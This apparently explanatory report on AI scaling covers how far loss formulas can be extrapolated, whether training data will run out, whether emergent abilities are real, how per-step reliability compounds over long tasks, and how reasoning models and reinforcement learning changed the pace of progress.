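GPT-6 Astra's training run used an estimated 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, about 500,000 times the largest fixed compute budget used to fit the 2022 formula and about 2,800 times the compute used to train Chinchilla. Outsiders who apply the public formulas to frontier models are therefore extrapolating far beyond any published test. OpenAI can presumably fit formulas to its own unpublished runs, so it has to extrapolate much less.

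Scaling-law predictions tend to be less accurate the further they extend beyond the fitted runs. When Li and colleagues fitted Farseer only to models of up to 1.9 billion parameters, its prediction for a 6.4-billion-parameter model was off by 0.6%. Adding models of up to 5.4 billion parameters reduced the error to 0.06%. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that the effect of a small error in the exponent grows with the logarithm of the distance from the fitted runs, and that a change in data or training method can alter the curve itself. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found many scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce and those from small models unreliable. The accurate forecasts for the Marin model and MAI-Base-2 show that careful work can overcome these problems when extrapolating a few hundredfold, but in both cases the smaller models were consistent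 in design with the large one.

The most serious uncertainty is how much reducible loss remains. Small runs never come close to the irreducible loss, so researchers have to infer it from a slight bend in the curve. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fitted the same data in two ways. A single power law with an irreducible loss close to zero gave an exponent of about 0.048, while a fit with a much higher irreducible loss gave 0.074. Tenfold compute would cut the reducible loss by 10% in the first case and 16% in the second, but the 10% applies to a much larger quantity. Percentages from different fits are therefore comparable only if the fits agree on the irreducible loss. The single power law also predicted losses that were too high for the largest runs, so a simple extrapolation can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

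The two fits to the 2022 experiments disagree in the same way. Hoffmann and colleagues put E at 1.693, and the corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues puts it 0.124 higher, at 1.817. On the corrected fit, a run of 10^27 FLOP has only 0.042 of reducible loss left, not much more than the standard error of 0.03 on E. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) points out that when the reducible loss is this small, the formula predicts almost the same loss for all ways of dividing the compute between model size and training data. Microsoft's formula, fitted to different text, leaves more room for improvement and predicts that going from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP would lower the total loss by about 2.5%.

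## Is there enough training data for much larger runs?

The next tenfold increase in training compute will probably require more data than developers have. They can make up most of the difference by repeating data and training somewhat larger models, so they should lose only a small part of the benefit. They could lose much more of the benefit from a second tenfold increase.

Larger runs need more data because the best use of extra compute is to enlarge the model and the dataset together. If the best ratio of tokens to active parameters is r, the rule that training compute C is about 6 × parameters × tokens gives

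tokens needed = √(r × C / 6).

Data needs therefore grow with the square root of compute, so fivefold annual growth in compute requires 2.2-fold annual growth in data. Datasets have grown a little faster than that, at 2.7-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts growth in the supply of web text at only about 3% a year.

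### How much usable text exists

The best-known estimate comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?* They estimated that Google's index holds 250 billion pages. At about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, their simulation gave a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. Experiments on filtering suggested that only 10–40% of web text is good enough to train on, which leaves roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens. After allowing for repeated training on the same text, they estimated an "effective stock" of 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

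The 300 trillion figure already includes repetition, but people sometimes quote it as the amount of text itself. For example, *A Stargate for Data*, an essay by willdepue, gives it as the total of useful public human text. Multiplying the figure by a further number of repeats counts the benefit of repetition twice.

Villalobos and colleagues forecast that a single training run would use the whole effective stock of text between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028, at about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. That assumes 20 tokens per parameter. At 100 tokens per parameter, a run would reach the limit at 6 × 10^27 FLOP. In an earlier version of the paper, they forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They revised that forecast after other researchers found that carefully filtered web text can be better than curated collections, and that models can learn from the same text more than once. Both findings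 increased the estimated supply, which is a reason to treat any exhaustion date with caution.

Newer work has not narrowed the range. In 2025 Epoch AI put public human text at between 100 and 1,000 trillion tokens and thought it might run out before 2030. Open datasets are much smaller. FineWeb, a collection of cleaned web text, holds 18.5 trillion tokens, according to *Repetition Mismatch* (2026).

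New pages will not change this much. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 0.7 billion addresses it had not previously visited. At the average page length above, those pages hold about 1.2 trillion tokens before filtering. Some of the new text is also machine-written. In a Pew study of nearly 500,000 English-language pages, a detector flagged AI-written text on around 10% of .com pages and 1% of .edu pages (reported in The Next Web, 2026). The share among recent pages is probably higher, since most of the web is older than the models.

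### A run that wants more data than exists

One analyst's 2026 estimate shows how a shortfall would work. It assumes that a developer has 200 trillion unique tokens, perhaps half of them text, and trains a mixture-of-experts model that activates an eighth of its parameters for each token. The best ratio for such a model is taken to be 120 tokens per active parameter. A run of 6 × 10^27 FLOP, about four times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, would then want

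√(120 × 6 × 10^27 / 6) ≈ 350 trillion tokens

and 2.9 trillion active parameters. The developer has too little data by a factor of 1.75.

The developer can still spend all the compute by splitting this factor of 1.75 equally between model size and repetition. Each grows by the square root of 1.75, or 1.32, so the model has 3.8 trillion active parameters and trains for 1.32 epochs, or passes through the 200 trillion tokens. About a third of the data is used twice.

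The table applies the same rule to other run sizes and shows how the results change if the 200 trillion figure is off by half in either direction.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens wanted | Epochs with 100 trillion unique tokens | Epochs with 200 trillion | Epochs with 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 × 10^27 (Astra, estimated) | 180 trillion | 1.3 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 × 10^27 | 350 trillion | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
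| 1.6 × 10^28 | 570 trillion | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 1.6 × 10^29 | 1,800 trillion | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.4 |

With 100 trillion tokens, the 6 × 10^27 FLOP run needs a model with 5.4 trillion active parameters, and the larger model costs more to serve to customers. With 300 trillion tokens, the data shortage almost disappears.

The ratio of 120 tokens per parameter matters as much as the size of the stock. It combines a ratio of about 40 from one large dense model with a threefold adjustment for sparsity, and there is little evidence for either number at this scale. At the older ratio of 20, the 6 × 10^27 FLOP run would need only 140 trillion tokens, and the stock would be more than enough.

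Dividing the shortfall equally is also only a rule of thumb. It matches one test in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026). With 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of compute, the standard formula gave a 700-million-parameter model and 10 epochs. The paper's formula gave a model about three times as large and 3 epochs, and that model predicted text clearly better. In the paper's two smaller tests, the best choice used more repetition. The results in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) favor repetition even more, and would suggest a model only slightly larger than usual and about 1.6 epochs for the 6 × 10^27 run.

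### What a repeated token is worth

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) helped make repeating training data an accepted practice. The team trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens. One model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained on the same 44 billion tokens four times. Its final loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained once on 178 billion unique tokens.

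They summarised their results in a formula for effective data. If U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of repeats after the first epoch, then

effective data = U + U × 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15)).

By this formula, training for four epochs is equivalent to training on 3.7 epochs of new text, and sixteen epochs are equivalent to about 10.5. Returns fade quickly beyond roughly sixteen epochs, and repetition can never be equivalent to more than 16 times the unique data.

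Later work found that heavy repetition can do harm, which this formula cannot represent. A model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting other text. Kim and colleagues trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens. With standard settings, loss eventually rose as they added epochs, and the largest model did worse than one less than half its size. Lovelace and colleagues, who trained hundreds of models for up to 16 epochs, found that each extra epoch did more harm than the last and that the harm was greater in larger models.

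Chai and Xiong measured the value of a repeated token directly, by finding how much new text would have produced the same loss. Their main set of models had 23 to 361 million parameters and trained for up to 16 epochs. In the second epoch, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a new one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after about

2.7 × (tokens per parameter)^0.24

epochs, where the tokens include repeats. That is four to five epochs for a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten at 300. In a separate experiment with a fixed corpus of a billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. A developer whose models outgrow the web is in the same position, so the sixteen epochs of the 2023 work are too optimistic a guide for frontier runs.

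These results allow a rough estimate of how much the data shortage would raise loss. If a repeated token is worth 0.9 of a new one and loss follows the corrected dense-model formula described earlier, the next tenfold run (1.6 × 10^28 FLOP) would finish with a reducible loss about 3% higher with 200 trillion unique tokens than with unlimited data. With 100 trillion, it would be about 6% higher. The extra compute cuts the reducible loss by a third, so most of the gain would remain.

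The next tenfold increase, to 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP, would lose more of its benefit to data limits. With 200 trillion unique tokens, and repeated tokens worth 0.8 times as much as new ones, it would cut the reducible loss by about 28% instead of 34%. With 100 trillion, the run would need 4.2 epochs. Repeated tokens would then be worth about half as much as new ones under Chai and Xiong's formula, and the cut would shrink to about 19%.

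The weak point in this calculation is the small scale of the experiments behind it. The largest used no more than a few hundred billion unique tokens, and most used fewer than ten billion. They also used dense models. A mixture-of-experts model has many more parameters to memorise text with, so it may tolerate less repetition.

### Getting more from the same data

Developers can also change how they train. Weight decay, a standard setting that pulls parameters towards zero, discourages memorisation. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount, and that loss kept falling as models grew when they used it. Lovelace and colleagues found that ten times the usual amount reduced the damage from repeating data by about 70%. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, hid random parts of the input during training, which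 had the same effect as having 1.3 times as much unique data.

Training several models separately and averaging their predictions saves more data. Kim and colleagues estimated that this method, combined with strong weight decay, could match the best result of standard training while using 5.17 times less data. The estimate extrapolates to infinitely many, infinitely large models. In a more practical experiment, they trained one small model to imitate a group of eight, and it kept 83% of the group's advantage.

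Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported a tenfold saving in data from a group of models with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on 100 million tokens. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that much data would train a model with 5 million parameters, so the group was 3,600 times larger than normal. Such methods use huge amounts of compute to reduce the data needed. A frontier developer that needs two or three times as much data as it has does not have nearly that much spare compute, so it would get only a small part of the saving.

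### Finding or making more

Synthetic text, meaning text generated by models, could be the largest new source of training data. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues found good evidence that training on such text helps in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the output and discard mistakes. The evidence was mixed for ordinary prose. Models trained repeatedly on their own output can lose the variety of human writing, although mixing in human text reduces the problem.

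Epoch AI noted that by 2025 leading developers were widely believed to rely heavily on synthetic data, but that it was still uncertain how far the benefits extend. Generating synthetic data also uses compute. Producing a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it, so a developer that generated all its data with a model of the same size would use at least a third more compute. Checking the output and discarding some of it would add to that.

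Images and video are plentiful, but their value for language models is harder to establish. Villalobos and colleagues counted each image or second of video as 30 tokens, which gave 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video, and judged this too little to prevent a shortage. Epoch AI later suggested that such data might expand the public stock tenfold or more. How much it adds depends on how many tokens each image counts as and, more importantly, on whether training on video improves a model at other tasks. Experiments cited by Villalobos and colleagues found some benefit from mixing text evenly with other kinds of data. The 200 trillion tokens in the worked example may already include a large amount of image and video data.

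Code has the clearest experimental support. Muennighoff and colleagues trained models with 4.2 billion parameters on mixtures of English and Python, and found that adding code could double the effective amount of data, even on tests of ordinary language. However, developers already train on code, so it offers them little new.

Private text is abundant. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, enough to postpone a shortage by about a year and a half. They doubted that developers would use much of it, because training on private messages would violate users' privacy, much of the writing is poor, and competing companies control it. A commenter on willdepue's essay argued that businesses with valuable records would insist that AI companies keep none of their data, because sharing it would give away their advantage.

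Paying people to write is too expensive for general pretraining. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing full time would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Paying for specialised material makes more sense. willdepue estimates that spending on outside data suppliers is about $7 billion a year and expects it to exceed $100 billion by 2030. If data becomes that expensive, developers will have more reason to train repeatedly on the data they have. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant (2026) derives a formula in which the best plan uses smaller datasets and more epochs as the price of data rises.

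### OpenAI's experience with GPT-4.5

The team that trained GPT-4.5 thought data had already become a tighter limit than compute. In a discussion summarised in Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, they said they were "no longer compute constrained" on the best models they could produce. They estimated that language models learn about 100,000 times less efficiently from data than people do, and expected progress to come from many 10% or 20% improvements in data efficiency. A developer would need four or five 20% improvements every year to offset the 2.2-fold annual growth in data needs.

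The team's view is hard to reconcile with a stock of 200 trillion tokens. GPT-4.5's compute, estimated from its hardware at 1–6 × 10^26 FLOP, would require only 45 to 110 trillion tokens at 120 tokens per active parameter, and fewer at lower ratios. Either OpenAI had far less than 200 trillion tokens of good data in 2024, or the team meant that better data would have improved the model more than extra chips. If OpenAI had that much less data, the table's 100-trillion column is more realistic.

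Epoch AI was more optimistic later in 2025, predicting that data would not stop training runs from growing before 2030 if either synthetic data or images and video proved useful enough. Astra's larger training run offers some support, since a shortage of data did not prevent it. But OpenAI has not disclosed how much of Astra's data was new, repeated or synthetic, so it is unclear how much the shortage hurt the model's performance.

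## Can a steady fall in loss produce a sudden gain in ability?

A steady fall in loss can produce a sudden gain on a particular task. Some of these jumps disappear when researchers give partial credit, but others remain. Even so, a score averaged over many tasks tends to rise smoothly.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected results from five families of models and plotted scores against training compute. On eight tasks, scores were no better than chance over a wide range of compute, then rose clearly above chance for larger models.

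GPT-3 models began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, while Google's LaMDA models needed 10^23. This fivefold gap shows that compute alone does not determine when an ability appears. Wei and colleagues noted that better data can make an ability appear with less compute. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 was still at chance at 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Its developers suspected that its design was the cause, but Google's PaLM, which had a similar design, later beat chance at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

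*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. If a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, it gets all L digits right with probability of about p^L. For a five-digit answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 lifts the score from 3% to 17%, and raising it to 0.9 lifts the score to 59%. Equal gains per digit therefore look like a slow start followed by a jump in the score. On a test with few questions, a model with a 3% chance of getting each answer right can also score zero.

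Researchers tested four models of the GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When only fully correct answers counted, the ability to do arithmetic seemed to appear suddenly as the models got larger. When the researchers instead counted the errors in the same answers, performance improved smoothly with size. By asking many more questions, they also found that even the smallest models did better than chance.

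They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the jumps earlier researchers had identified in BIG-Bench appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and picking the right option. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth. Wei and colleagues had themselves found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already falling in models that still scored at chance.

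### Thresholds that survive a change of scoring

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same data and tested them on 12 sets of questions. On eight sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, models of every size stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold remained on two of these four, the exam collections MMLU (in English) and C-Eval (in Chinese), when the researchers used the Brier score or the probability of the correct answer. Past the threshold, scores climbed gradually rather than all at once.

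Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also found that the threshold on MMLU remained when they used a continuous measure, as did one on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. They added that people often care about an all-or-nothing result, so a smoother measure may not capture what matters in practice.

Part of the MMLU threshold may come from the test's format. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the sudden rise to models learning to answer multiple-choice questions in the required form. If so, the models' knowledge could have been growing steadily before the rise.

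Zhao and colleagues also found that chance affects when a jump occurs. They trained small models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data, then tested the models on longer numbers than those used in training. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that mostly had not. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. A developer who trains only one model of each size would see a sudden jump if an unlucky run at one size were followed by a lucky run at the next.

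They repeated the test with a language model of 0.5 billion parameters, resetting its last layers and retraining it 80 times. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training data, the runs again split into two groups, and the split remained when they measured loss instead of accuracy. With a model three times larger, all the runs scored at around chance or better. These experiments are small and somewhat artificial, and nobody can afford to train a frontier model 80 times to see whether the same happens.

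Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict for another reason. A larger model might raise the probability of the right answer from 2% to 4% but raise that of a tempting wrong answer from 1% to 5%. It would then choose the wrong answer, even though it predicts the right one better than the smaller model did. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured this effect in five model families on twelve benchmarks. On the science test ARC Challenge, the probability of the right answer rose closely with compute for about 90% of questions. When they compared that probability with those of the other options, the share fell to 40%. Using the Brier score did not fix this, so a scoring rule can remove a jump without making the score easy to predict.

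### How small gains in reliability add up

Long tasks are often all-or-nothing in practice, because one uncorrected mistake can spoil the result. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for the length of task a model can complete. If each step succeeds with probability p, then H steps in a row succeed with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a target success rate s gives

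H = ln(s) / ln(p).

For a 50% success rate and p = 0.98, H is 0.693 / 0.0202, or about 34 steps. At p = 0.99, H is about 69 steps.

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Success on a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 14 | 4 | 8% |
| 98% | 34 | 11 | 36% |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 61% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 | 78% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 95% |

When errors are rare, halving the error rate per step doubles the length of task a model can do. On a test of single steps, these doublings look like shrinking gains in accuracy, from 98% to 99% and then to 99.5%. Sinha and colleagues therefore warn that short tests can make progress seem to be slowing when that length is still growing quickly.

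Compounding alone does not put a model above the trend. If the error rate per step halves at regular intervals, the length of task that models can complete at a given success rate doubles at regular intervals, which is the pattern METR has measured in its time horizon. The jump appears mainly when task length is held fixed, as with the 50-step task, where success rises from 8% to 61% as the reliability of each step improves from 95% to 99%.

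If errors fall no faster than loss, larger training runs can explain only part of the growth in task length that METR measured. A tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by about a third. If the error rate per step fell by the same share, tasks could be only 1.5 times as long. Doubling their length would take about 47 times as much compute. At fivefold growth a year, that would take 29 months, while METR's measured doubling time is 4.3 months. Either errors on these tasks fall much faster than the loss, or most of the gain comes from something other than larger pretraining runs.

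### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. Sinha and colleagues tested the first two assumptions with a deliberately easy task. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Most models did the first step almost perfectly, but even the best ordinary model, with 32 billion parameters, completed fewer than half of its attempts by the fifteenth turn.

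The models became less reliable as the task went on. When the researchers planted wrong totals earlier in the conversation, the models made more mistakes afterwards than the conversation's length alone explained, so the errors were not independent. Models that reason before answering did not have this weakness. In the same 2025 tests, GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, compared with 432 for the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet.

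Making a task longer can make its first steps harder. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ruiqi Zhao ran four experiments in which two open models did the same task at two lengths, the longer with twice as many steps. In all four, the models were less accurate on the shared first steps when the task was longer. Most of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists the models had to read. A success rate measured on short tasks would therefore overstate how far a model can get on long ones.

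A model can complete longer tasks if it corrects its errors. One that makes an error in 2% of steps but notices and repairs half of those errors gets as far as one that makes an error in 1% of steps and repairs none. Learning to check its work could therefore double the length of task a model can do, even if it made as many mistakes as before. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found from transcripts that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes than an early GPT-4, which often repeated actions that had failed.

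METR's data also do not fit a constant risk of failure. Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that a model's chance of failing might be the same for each minute a task would take a human. Tasks that a model completes 80% of the time would then be about a third as long as those it completes half the time, as in the table. METR found that they were only a quarter to a sixth as long.

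One explanation is that the risk falls as a task proceeds, and Zhao reports that Ord has since adopted this view. But the same pattern would appear if the risk were constant within each task and some tasks were harder than others of the same length. Zhao proved that success rates at different lengths cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The formula therefore helps explain why reliability matters so much, but it is a poor way to calculate how long a task a particular model can do.

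### When a model becomes worth using

A smooth improvement can also cross the point where using a model starts to pay. Suppose that a job takes an hour by hand, and that giving it to a model and checking the result takes half an hour. If the model fails, the user has to do the job anyway. The expected time with the model is

30 + 60 × (1 − success rate) minutes.

The model saves the user time only if it succeeds on more than half of its jobs. If a job has 50 steps and the model completes each with probability 0.98, it succeeds 36% of the time, and the user loses about 8 minutes per job on average. At 0.99 it succeeds 61% of the time, and the user saves about 6 minutes. An improvement of one percentage point per step, which might barely change an index of general capability, is enough to move the user from ignoring the model to relying on it.

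The threshold depends on the user as well as the model. If checking took 20 minutes instead of 30, the model would already be worth using at 0.98. If some mistakes got past the check and caused damage, the user would need a higher success rate. Better checking tools or a lower price can therefore produce a jump in use without any change in the model.

Users who need high reliability have to wait longer. By METR's ratio, the task length that models complete 80% of the time is two to two and a half doublings behind the length they complete 50% of the time. At the current pace of one doubling every 4.3 months, this is a delay of about 9 to 11 months. Different users will therefore notice the same improvement at different times, and total use may grow smoothly even if each user switches suddenly. A sharp rise in total use would require many jobs with similar thresholds.

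### Predicting benchmark scores

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, looked for patterns across many published models instead of training their own. They found that three underlying measures explained about 97% of the variation in standard benchmark scores, and that the first, a kind of general ability, explained nearly 80%. They used these measures to predict how stronger models would do on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. Performance on these tasks followed smooth S-shaped curves, which they could often predict from models that scored only slightly above chance. They also used weaker models to predict GPT-4's scores on two tests of multi-step tasks.

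Most of these predictions use some scores to predict others. Predictions from training compute alone were much worse, because model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. Within a single family, general ability rose steadily with the logarithm of compute.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion from existing data. On most of the tasks they examined, scores did not follow a simple function of the loss. Some scores fell as models improved, some moved up and down, and some showed no trend. The pattern also changed with the details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one study but rose steadily in another.

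The two groups disagree partly over what counts as predictable. Lourie and colleagues treat a sudden S-shaped rise as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate from a few models, while Ruan and colleagues had enough models to fit the curve. Lourie and colleagues' result is the better guide for someone with a few models and one task.

A more controlled test came from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models at a fixed ratio of data to parameters and fitted each benchmark's accuracy Q directly to compute C:

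−ln(Q) = A / C^α.

Fitting the score directly predicted larger models' scores better than predicting the loss first and then converting it into a score, because the two-step method adds up the errors from both steps. But the fit used only runs that scored at least 5 percentage points above chance, so it cannot show when a model will first beat chance.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how well the best models perform after post-training for a given amount of pretraining compute. They drew a line meant to lie above 98% of models and checked whether it still did for later releases. The line held up well on four benchmarks, but on difficult mathematics the best attainable score kept rising at the same compute.

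| Study | Models | Tasks | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 models in 21 families | 4 "emergent" tasks | Usually fitted to 47 weaker models and tested on 30 stronger ones | Scores close to the predicted curves |
| Lourie and colleagues | Models from an earlier study | 46 | Whether scores follow a simple function of loss | 18 tasks (39%) did |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 130 training runs | 12 | Up to 6.7 times more compute | Average error 2.0 points, largest 5.6 |
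| Zhang and colleagues | About 7,000 model versions | 6 | Later models with similar compute | Share below the line within 2 points of target on 4 tasks |

The 2-point error in the last row is in the share of models below the line, not in benchmark scores. Zhang and colleagues also compared only models within the same range of compute, so their result is little help in predicting what a larger run would achieve.

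Two other papers report small errors in short-range forecasts. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) predicted a combined score of 0.384 for a model left out of the fit, and the actual score was 0.387. It used the loss on each task's correct answers, which tracks accuracy more closely than the loss on general text. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) forecast substitute measures of ability at nearly twice the post-training compute, with an average error of about 4% of each measure's range. Converting those measures into benchmark scores would add more error.

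Loss predicts ability best when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments*, which shares two authors with the critical 2025 study, relies on evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if their designs differ. Frontier developers often change their data between models, so a lower loss on new data may not bring the gain in ability expected from the old data.

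Most of these studies used far less compute than frontier training runs. Krajewski and colleagues' largest test run used about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/40,000 of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI made the longest-range forecast, predicting GPT-4's average performance on the programming test HumanEval from models trained with as little as a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Results on individual problems still sometimes got worse as models grew.

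### Which jumps can be forecast

| Kind of jump | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score on a test where models already beat chance | Often within a few points, if the training method stays the same | Often predictable up to about 7 times more compute |
| First score above chance | Not reliably predictable | Sometimes predictable up to 4 times more compute |
| Ability that only some training runs learn | Roughly predictable from the successful runs | Predictable only as a probability |
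| Model becomes worth using | Depends on how many users share the threshold | Predictable if costs and future reliability are known |
| Ability that nobody has thought to test | Not predictable | Not predictable |

The figure of four times more compute comes from Snell and colleagues. They trained weak models further on examples of a task, which made the ability appear earlier, and then worked out when it would appear without that extra training. On four benchmarks, they predicted the loss at which the ability appears to within 0.1. That was precise enough for small models, whose loss falls quickly, but would be nearly useless at the frontier, because increasing compute from 10^24 to 10^28 FLOP lowers the loss by only 0.115 on the corrected fit to the 2022 scaling experiments.

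Replacing H100s one for one with GB200s gives 2.5 times more compute, which is within the range of these tests. A tenfold increase is outside the range of most of them, so outsiders have little basis for predicting which new abilities it will bring.

An average over many tasks is easier to predict than the score on a single task. As Schaeffer and colleagues note, earlier work found clearer trends when it combined dozens of benchmarks, because jumps on separate tasks partly average out. A sudden gain in general capability would require many tasks to cross their thresholds at about the same loss. The four tasks Du and colleagues studied did so, but two were the same mathematics problems in English and Chinese, and the other two were both exams.

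## How do reinforcement learning and inference change the picture?

The clearest recent acceleration in AI capability followed a change in training method, not a new chip. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, before large sales of Blackwell chips began. Since then, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 14 points a year, while models without reasoning training have gained 6. New hardware still matters for this kind of progress because reinforcement learning and long reasoning depend heavily on how much memory a group of chips shares.

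### Learning from checked answers

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) describes a typical procedure. The model attempts the same problem 16 times, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method then subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so right attempts get +0.75 and wrong ones get −0.25. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every adjusted reward is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

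Reinforcement learning uses chips differently from pretraining. In pretraining, the text already exists, so chips can process thousands of its tokens at once. In reinforcement learning, the model has to write an answer before it can learn from it, and it writes one token at a time because each token depends on those before it. For every token, the chips read the model's parameters from memory and do only a little arithmetic with them. Much of the chips' arithmetic speed goes unused, so a FLOP count understates how much chip time reinforcement learning takes.

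Developers usually split their chips into generators, which write answers, and trainers, which update the model. If one group has to wait for the other, its chips sit idle. Khatri and colleagues reached about the same final score with less compute by sending updated parameters to the generators while they were still writing.

How much compute reinforcement learning uses is uncertain even for DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that has disclosed the most about it. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* estimates that DeepSeek-R1 generated about 2 trillion tokens in reinforcement learning and used 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 20% of the compute used in pretraining. Khatri and colleagues put the share for a sister model, R1-Zero, at 3.75%.

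### What the change of method was worth

Epoch AI's estimate that reasoning methods can replace about nine-tenths of pretraining compute comes from comparing pairs of models. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fits a curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's non-reasoning models. It uses the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. A similar comparison of two Claude models gave multiples between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

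On some benchmarks, reasoning methods improved performance as much as about 17 months of growth in compute would have, while probably adding less than 20% to training compute. But they also use more compute each time the model answers. In the Claude comparison, about half of the gain came from the training and half from letting the model think for longer, which made its answers 10 to 20 times as long. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement.

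Other measures also show the acceleration. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted later results. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily fail to show an acceleration.

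The eight extra points a year on the index add up to 16 points over two years, most of the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The faster trend began too early for Blackwell to have triggered it, but it might not have lasted without Blackwell, which made long answers cheaper from 2025. Developers adopted reinforcement learning and longer reasoning within a few months of each other, so the dates can't be used to separate their effects.

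### Why the rapid growth could not last

OpenAI used ten times as much compute to train o3's reasoning as it had for o1, and released o3 about four months after the full version of o1. That pace could last only while reinforcement learning was a small part of total training compute.

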